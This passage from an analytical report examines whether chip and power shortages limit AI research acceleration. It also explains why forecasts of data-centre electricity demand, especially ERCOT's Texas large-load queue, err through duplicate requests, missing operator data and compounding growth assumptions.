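The evidence for the model is decent but narrow. Across the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ mainly in size, the predicted straight-line relationship between training compute and time horizon on a logarithmic scale explains 91% of the variation in time horizon, or 95% after correcting for differences in the ratio of training data to model size. Returns to compute seem to fall slightly for the largest models. If they do fall, delays get longer, and AI that completes week-long tasks half the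 time arrives seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model has a smaller effect, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

The AI Futures Project points to a recent doubling time of about four months, faster than the trend the study used. Unless growth in research computing also sped up, progress is less closely tied to computing than the formula implies. The faster doubling may have come from developers starting to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Kokotajlo favours this explanation. The boost should fade once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training compute.

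The most important assumption is that more researchers, human or AI, can't make up for a shortage of chips. If AI could do the research with the chips a company already has, the delays could be far shorter.

### Can AI research advance without more chips?

Suppose a developer gets a hundred times as many researchers because AI does the work, but no more chips for experiments. Economists describe how far the researchers can make up for the missing chips with the elasticity of substitution. A common formula is:

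research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). The table shows how much research effort increases if labour grows and compute stays the same. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of labour × compute.

| Increase in labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.8x | 3.2x | 4.3x |
| 100x | 2.0x | 10x | 30x |
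| 1,000x | 2.0x | 32x | 266x |

If the elasticity of substitution between chips and research labour is below 1, chips are a bottleneck. At 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double the research effort. Above 1, labour can substitute for chips, and a power shortage would do little to stop AI from speeding up its own development.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by fitting two versions of this kind of formula to data on the computing and staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

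A large part of the problem is that nobody knows how large a model researchers need to test an idea. If small models are enough, a fixed number of chips allows plenty of experiments, and clever researchers can choose better ones. But if the test model has to be nearly as large as the latest one, each experiment needs more computing as models grow. To find out, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of staff and computing. A cheaper option they suggest is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the chips.

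Data on past algorithms support those who see chips as a bottleneck. One study they cite finds that algorithms for pretraining improved 2.5x a year at frontier scale but only 1.5x at small scale. Many improvements therefore help only in large runs, and a developer whose clusters stopped growing would gain less from the next improvement. But researchers may have found these algorithms because their clusters were growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work in small runs, as university labs already do.

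Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know the elasticity. They ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in computing or human staff, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It requires:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term they use 6.5, the number of ECI points models gain when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They assume better algorithms help as much as more training compute. The condition then holds if one more ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15.

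Anthropic's staff said in a 2026 survey that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Studies in early 2025 had found no clear benefit from AI. The index rose 16 points over roughly the same period, which works out to a gain of 9% per point. That is below the threshold, and the true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and staff are only one input to research.

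The figure may be rising, though. The AI Futures Project notes that reported productivity at Anthropic went from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. If the ECI had risen at its usual 15 points a year, that would be 14% per point, almost at the threshold. But the real figure is lower because Mythos Preview was well above the ECI trend. The two surveys also asked different groups of people. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. It wouldn't use that many chips for coding if the coding weren't useful, but AI researchers evidently need chips too.

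A result below the threshold means that, without new chips, each improvement takes longer than the last, so progress slows gradually rather than stopping at once.

A test of AI agents on a real research task supports the view that computing power is a bottleneck. METR had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars on computing. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, and their returns diminished more slowly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. The agents' result comes from a single run, and a better model might find harder improvements.

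In the AI Futures Model, progress after full automation depends largely on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Better taste produces more progress from the same chips. With median settings and improvements in taste alone, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

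Two economists who worked on the 2026 paper wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. That seems fair, because although the current numbers suggest that a shortage of chips would slow research, they rest on surveys and on rough estimates from before AI did much of the research.

### Could AI speed up the supply of chips and power?

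More capable AI could also loosen these limits, and it already does so by bringing in revenue. AI companies' revenue has grown about 3x a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and the AI Futures Project finds that the leading developer's revenue grew tenfold for every 15-point gain on the ECI. Better models therefore help pay for more data centres, although most of the money still comes from investors. However, more spending does little to shorten the wait for a power line.

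AI could also design better chips or help build factories and power plants. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI fully automates software research and does 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes explosive within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. However, the 5% is an assumption, and the simulation can't show whether AI is shortening the time it takes to design a chip or build a power plant.

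The AI Futures Model leaves this loop out, so its forecasters adjust for it using their own judgement. One of them thinks that, with the loop included, AI would be quite unlikely to take more than five years to get from automated coding to outperforming top experts in almost everything. They accept that hardware takes longer to improve than software, but think a year might be enough to make a substantial difference.

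Chip design is the more promising place for AI to help, because better chips need no new grid connection. For example, a site with a fixed power supply might replace a fifth of its chips every year, while the efficiency of new chips normally improves 40% a year. If AI made one year's new chips twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been, the site's total computing power would be 35% higher in the first year. The full benefit would take five years to arrive, because the older chips would be replaced gradually.

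AI has less room to speed up construction. It might cut months from a grid study, but much of the wait for a transmission line or a gas plant is for permits, equipment and physical work. AI that arrives in 2028 could therefore do little to increase the power available in 2029, unless it could also get factories built and permits approved much faster.

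## Why the models and forecasts err

Two forecasts for Texas show how widely experts can disagree. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, gives a preliminary peak demand of 368 GW for 2032 in its filing *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026). That is four times the record, and large new users such as data centres account for most of the increase. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues at the consultancy DNV and at ERCOT itself expect data centres to draw only about 14 GW at the state's peak in 2035.

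The forecasts differ mainly because they start from different evidence. ERCOT had to use the requests that utilities passed on, while Rosenberg and colleagues checked which projects looked real and measured how much power existing sites use. But even careful forecasters lack important data, and a small error in a growth rate leads to a large error in the forecast within a few years.

### What operators don't disclose

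Operators rarely publish a site's power draw, its water use on the hottest day, its chip utilization or the number of chips it retires. Forecasters have to estimate these figures, and their assumptions can change the results a lot.

| Missing figure | What forecasters use instead | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Power of one site | Satellite images, permits, company statements | About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 |
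| Water use on the peak day | Yearly use times an assumed peaking factor | A factor of 6 instead of 3 doubles the water capacity needed |
| Chip retirements | Lives from company accounts | If shipments grow 60% a year, replacement takes 4% of them with a seven-year life and 24% with a three-year one |
| Utilisation in training | 30–40% of rated speed | A site does a third more computing at 40% than at 30% |

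Satellite images and public records fill some of the gaps. Rosenberg and colleagues used images, permits, local news and interviews with developers to check sites that made up 55% of the capacity in the population they sampled. An image can show that a building exists and how much cooling equipment it has, and an air permit lists a site's generators, but neither can show how many chips are running or how old they are.

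Reporting rules help only if operators answer. When Texas surveyed data centres about water and power in 2026, 28 companies replied, covering 92 facilities (Texas Tribune, 2026), some of which weren't open yet. *Texas asked data centers to report their water use* (Hunt, 2026) gives the number of data centres in the state as 341, so the replies covered at most 27% of them.

The law requires data center operators in Texas to answer a separate water survey, but the response rate was only 17%. According to Texas Public Radio (2026), the state uses the results to prepare its 50-year water plan, and staff fill the gaps with municipal water sales, past records and commercial databases. Inside Climate News' *There's No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators* reports that more than 200 operators failed to respond. The survey covers each site's annual water use but not how it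 cools its chips.

Even complete answers would leave out peak water use, the figure a town most needs. *Transparency on the Water Demand of AI Infrastructure* (Kassir, 2026) finds that more than half of the state reporting bills introduced in early 2026 don't mention it. The chairman of a Texas House committee wants operators to disclose how much water they use and where it comes from, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Data Center Boom Spurs Push for Transparency on Water Use*. Those two facts wouldn't show whether the local treatment plant could serve a site in a heatwave.

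The audit that Texas began in August may reveal more. ERCOT plans to verify information from about 250 to 300 large users and to ask them about water, ownership and tax incentives, according to KERA News' *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). But state regulators conceded that they have no explicit authority over the questions about community impact and will rely on voluntary statements (Holland & Knight, 2026). The audit covers users seeking a grid connection, so it will probably miss sites that generate all their own power. The chairman of the state's utility commission has asked lawmakers to make data centres register with the state (Texas Tribune, 2026), which would at least produce a complete list.

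### One project, several requests

Vegas (2026) reports in *ERCOT Update* that by June 2026 large users had asked to connect 474 GW to the Texas grid, about 90% of it for data centres. Some of these requests are for the same project. Wilson and Meyer (2025), in *Forecasting for Large Loads*, explain that developers often apply to several utilities and intend to complete only some of the projects.

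Suppose ten developers each want one 1 GW site, and each applies in three places. The queues then total 30 GW, although the developers will build only 10 GW. If waits get longer and each developer applies in five places, the queues grow to 50 GW without any increase in demand.

Nobody knows how much of the Texas queue for large grid connections consists of duplicate requests. Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* notes that large users don't face the standard disclosure rules that apply to power plants. A 2025 state law requires these users to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas, according to POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. That should expose duplicates within the state, but not those filed in other states, such as Ohio.

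Many requests are also at an early stage. ERCOT is now studying large users together in a process called Batch Zero. In late July, Vegas sorted the requests by whether they qualified, and his categories add up to 498 GW, slightly more than the June total.

| Status in late July 2026 | Requests |
|---|---|
| No qualifying study | 274 GW |
| Study done, but no technical model of the site | 20 GW |
| Eligible, but ERCOT must study how much the grid can serve | 114 GW |
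| Eligible, category undecided | 25 GW |
| Eligible as "base load", with studies complete | 65 GW |

Past projects give a rough idea of how much developers will build. Wilson and Meyer cite ERCOT's finding that 55.4% of the large projects due in 2024 were in service by February 2025. Data centres due between 2022 and 2024 drew only 49.8% of the power they had requested. If both rates apply, a request for 1 GW leads to:

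1,000 MW × 0.554 × 0.498 = 276 MW

At that rate, the 474 GW queue would become 131 GW, and the 205 GW of eligible requests would become 57 GW. The 131 GW figure is probably much too high, because the rates come from projects planned before the AI boom filled the queue with speculative requests. However, some of the projects missing in February 2025 were late and may have opened since.

By April 2026, ERCOT (2026) had recorded large users drawing 5.9 GW, or 1.3% of the 445.8 GW requested by then. That percentage is a misleading guide to how many of the projects will succeed, because most weren't due to open for years.

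There is more evidence that sites use about half the power they request. Rosenberg and colleagues examined 54 data centres and found that peak demand levels off after two years at an average of 40% to 50% of the approved connection. In ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), users approved for 9,042 MW reached a combined peak of 3,883 MW, or 43%, though some hadn't started operating. These results may not apply to frontier AI, because only six of the 54 sites were large AI data centres, and AI sites use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average.

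ERCOT knows that its 368 GW forecast is inflated. It said the forecast "is not a prediction of what will be built", and ERCOT (2026) reports that few people in the industry found it credible. In June, the state's regulator told ERCOT to plan with the base-load requests instead. This will introduce new errors in both directions. The new plan leaves out the 114 GW that still needs study, some of which developers will build, and it counts 65 GW for base-load sites that will draw only 32 GW if they use half of what they asked for.

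Deposits can't remove all the weak projects, because Batch Zero requires only $50,000 per megawatt, well under 1% of the cost of a frontier data centre. Signed contracts may also overstate future demand. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that one utility, AEP Texas, has contracts for 41 GW of new demand by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the whole ERCOT region to have 42 GW of data centres by then, including those already open.

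### Errors in both directions

In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, recalls that even top officials believed such claims and that companies built hundreds of unneeded power plants, though deregulation also encouraged that boom. In 2023, data centres used only 4.4% of American electricity, and adding home computers and networks would still leave the total far below half.

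Forecasts of data-centre electricity use go wrong when they treat the electricity needed for each task as fixed. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) found that the work done by the world's data centres grew about 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6%. A forecaster who predicted the growth in computing correctly but held electricity per task constant would have overestimated electricity use in 2018 about sixfold.

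Part of that improvement came from moving work to large, efficient data centres, a gain operators could make only once. When AI took off, most utilities were still forecasting electricity demand with statistical models based on past trends in population, the economy and the weather, which couldn't predict an AI boom.

American utilities' forecasts in 2022 added up to 24 GW of growth in peak demand over the following years, but by 2025 they expected 166 GW by 2030, according to Wilson and Meyer. The newer figure is also a forecast, so it doesn't prove how wrong the old one was. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of AI capacity in the United States in 2030 is better evidence of forecasting error, because data centres had probably reached most of that capacity by late 2026.

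Sceptics have also underestimated recent growth. In May 2025, Lovins repeated an estimate that AI would use 11% of the power consumed by the world's data centres that year, or about 6 GW on average. Epoch AI's count of AI chips at the end of 2025 implies average use of 18 to 24 GW, three to four times as much. Growth during the year explains some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

### How small errors compound

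Modellers often forecast power with a formula like this:

future power = current power × (growth of computing ÷ growth of efficiency)^years

Suppose a developer uses 1 GW today and doubles its computing every year, while its hardware becomes 40% more efficient each year, the rate Epoch AI gives. After five years it needs (2 ÷ 1.4)^5, or 5.9 GW. If efficiency improves by only 30% a year, it needs (2 ÷ 1.3)^5, or 8.6 GW. Lowering the annual efficiency gain by ten percentage points therefore raises the power needed for the same computing by 45%.

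| Change to the example | Power after five years | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 GW | |
| Efficiency improves 30% a year | 8.6 GW | +45% |
| Efficiency improves 26% a year | 10.1 GW | +69% |
| Computing grows 2.2x a year | 9.6 GW | +61% |
| Computing grows 1.8x a year | 3.5 GW | −41% |
| Everything happens one year late | 4.2 GW | −30% |
| Current power is really 1.4 GW | 8.3 GW | +40% |

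The 45% figure is for a site where every chip is as efficient as the newest. If equal amounts of power instead go to chips bought in each of the five years, the slower improvement raises the site's power needs by 30%, because efficiency had fallen less far behind the 40% trend when the older chips were bought.

An error in the starting figure carries through to the result without growing, but it can be very large. For example, EPRI's and Epoch AI's figures for the world's AI capacity in 2025 differ by a factor of three.

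Forecasters can make an even bigger mistake by confusing two meanings of efficiency. Lovins writes that AI's technical efficiency quadruples roughly every year, which presumably includes better algorithms as well as better hardware. Over five years, that rate would produce a 1,024-fold improvement, compared with 5.4-fold for hardware that improves 40% a year. A forecaster who used the fourfold rate to convert FLOP into electricity would underestimate demand by a factor of 190.

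Forecast errors don't usually all point the same way. If three unrelated inputs are each typically off by a factor of 1.5, the combined error is typically about a factor of 2, though it would be 3.4 if all three errors compounded. Some inputs also offset each other. The rebound effect works in reverse when chips improve slowly, so demand would probably rise by less than the 45% in the example.

### Limits that move, and averages that hide them

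Many models treat limits as fixed even though companies can find ways around them. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, for example, left out the power stations that developers could fund on their own. Assuming that companies can always adapt is the opposite mistake, since on-site power also faces shortages and delays.

National averages don't show local shortages, such as the one in the Indiana town whose water system was too small for Meta's campus. Wilson and Meyer find that most electricity forecasts give locations only for projects with contracts, which makes it hard to plan power lines for the rest.

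Forecasts based on averages are also less reliable when a few projects are very large. About half of the data centre capacity due in the next several years is at projects of at least 1 GW. If a utility expects 4 GW of growth, cancelling one 1 GW project could remove a quarter of it.

Delays can greatly change a forecast for a given year. In Rosenberg and colleagues' base case, the ERCOT region has 35.8 GW of data centres in 2027, including cryptocurrency mines. In their low case, which delays projects by one to two years and assumes that some fail, it has 19.4 GW. The cases are much closer in 2028, at 43.9 and 39.8 GW. Delays therefore matter most in forecasts of the next year or two, whereas an error in a growth rate grows with time.

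The low case looks more realistic for 2027. In the base case, Texas adds 21 GW in one year, more than the 16 GW that AI data centres added worldwide in 2026.

Delays also vary between sites. Of the 28 cloud data centres that Rosenberg and colleagues examined, half began computing within 88 days of first drawing power, but a tenth took more than 1,042 days. A model that gives every project the average delay can exaggerate booms and busts. In the earlier example of a region that needs 140 GW, capacity overshoots by 30 GW when every data centre takes three years to open. If half take one year and half take five, the average is the same, but the overshoot falls to 21 GW. The quick projects reduce the shortage early, so developers order less new capacity.

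### Shocks outside the models

Political decisions can interrupt construction without any warning in the data. After the Texas governor ordered the audit, BloombergNEF warned that it could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Rosenberg and colleagues expect less than that in the whole ERCOT region in 2035, 48 GW of data centres, so BloombergNEF must be counting many projects that they don't think developers will build.

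In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, caused by the war in Iran, probably wouldn't derail AI data centre construction but could slow it and disrupt investment from the Gulf. Modellers can simulate such a crisis, but they have too few past cases to estimate how likely it is.

A forecast can help cause the events that prove it wrong. The governor justified the Texas audit partly by noting that the queue was more than five times the state's record demand. ERCOT then paused new connections, and officials said the pause could affect its next long-term forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). The inflated queue thus led to a delay that also affects real projects.

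### Why different models fit the same history

The AI boom is so recent that very different models can match the data. Suppose AI data centres had 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025 and 48 GW a year later, close to Epoch AI's estimates. The table compares steady growth of 60% a year with growth that slows as capacity approaches an arbitrary ceiling of 300 GW.

| End of year | Steady growth | Growth with a ceiling |
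|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 19 GW | 18 GW |
| 2025 | 30 GW | 30 GW |
| 2026 | 48 GW | 48 GW |
| 2027 | 77 GW | 74 GW |
| 2028 | 123 GW | 108 GW |
| 2030 | 315 GW | 187 GW |

The two curves are almost identical up to 2027. Even in 2028 they differ by only 14%, so an estimate that could be off by 20% wouldn't show which was right. By 2030, the steady-growth curve gives 69% more capacity than the other. Fitting past data well is therefore weak evidence that a model is right about a limit that growth hasn't reached yet.

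Rosenberg and colleagues have this problem too. They use a single year of changes, 2024 to 2025, to estimate how growth divides among American counties, and planned capacity was rising exceptionally fast that year. They acknowledge that another year could give very different results, and that duplicate projects outside Texas may have distorted the model.

### How well modellers have tested their work

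Modellers can test a forecast properly only with data they didn't use to build it. Most checks on published work are weaker than that.

| Work | Check so far | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Ngwerume and colleagues, cooling | Compared with measurements from one supercomputer | Accuracy at other sites |
| Kim and colleagues, electricity | Adjusted to match observed electricity use | Accuracy in later years |
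| Whitfill and colleagues, AI progress | Explains 91% of the variation across two model families | What happens when computing growth slows |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, Texas | Checked a large sample of planned sites | Whether those sites open on time |
| SemiAnalysis, data centre capacity | Forecast changed little in six months | Whether the forecast was right |
| Guliyeva and colleagues, World3 | Proof of concept | Accuracy of the AI inputs |

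Agreement between forecasts doesn't reliably show that they are accurate, because forecasters often use the same inputs. Rosenberg and colleagues take their national growth rates from the IEA, BloombergNEF and other published forecasts, so any error in those forecasts would carry over into their long-term results.

Other people also need to be able to repeat the calculation. In 2025, ERCOT cut its forecast for 2031 from 218 GW to 150 GW, partly by applying past completion rates and assuming a 180-day delay. S&P Global (2025) reported that a state commissioner applied the 48% and 55% discounts ERCOT had mentioned and got different numbers from ERCOT's. ERCOT was probably right to lower the forecast, but she couldn't check the size of the cut.

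A stronger test would withhold recent data from a model. The DNV model by Özgün and colleagues starts in 1980, so a tester could run it with data only up to 2015 and compare its results with the following ten years. Without new settings, it should predict both the nearly flat demand of the late 2010s and the later boom, and do better than a simple rule such as repeating the previous year's growth rate. A model that needs the AI boom as an input would not predict the boom in this test, which would show how much its forecasts depend on the modeller's assumptions about AI.

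Chip rental prices and inventories could distinguish between models that predict the same total growth. If chips are the main limit, rental prices should stay high and new chips should go into service soon after delivery. If power is the main limit, chips should accumulate in warehouses, and owners short of power should replace old chips that still work. A model that tracks only total capacity can't distinguish these cases, so modellers would also need to predict rental prices, stored chips and retirements.

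Wilson and Meyer recommend a shared national database that would let utilities compare what large users requested with what they later built and used. It would have to protect customers' identities and would need several years of results to be useful for sites as large as 1 GW. Forecasts for Texas can be tested sooner, because the base and low cases for 2027 are 16 GW apart, enough for satellite images and grid data to show which was closer.
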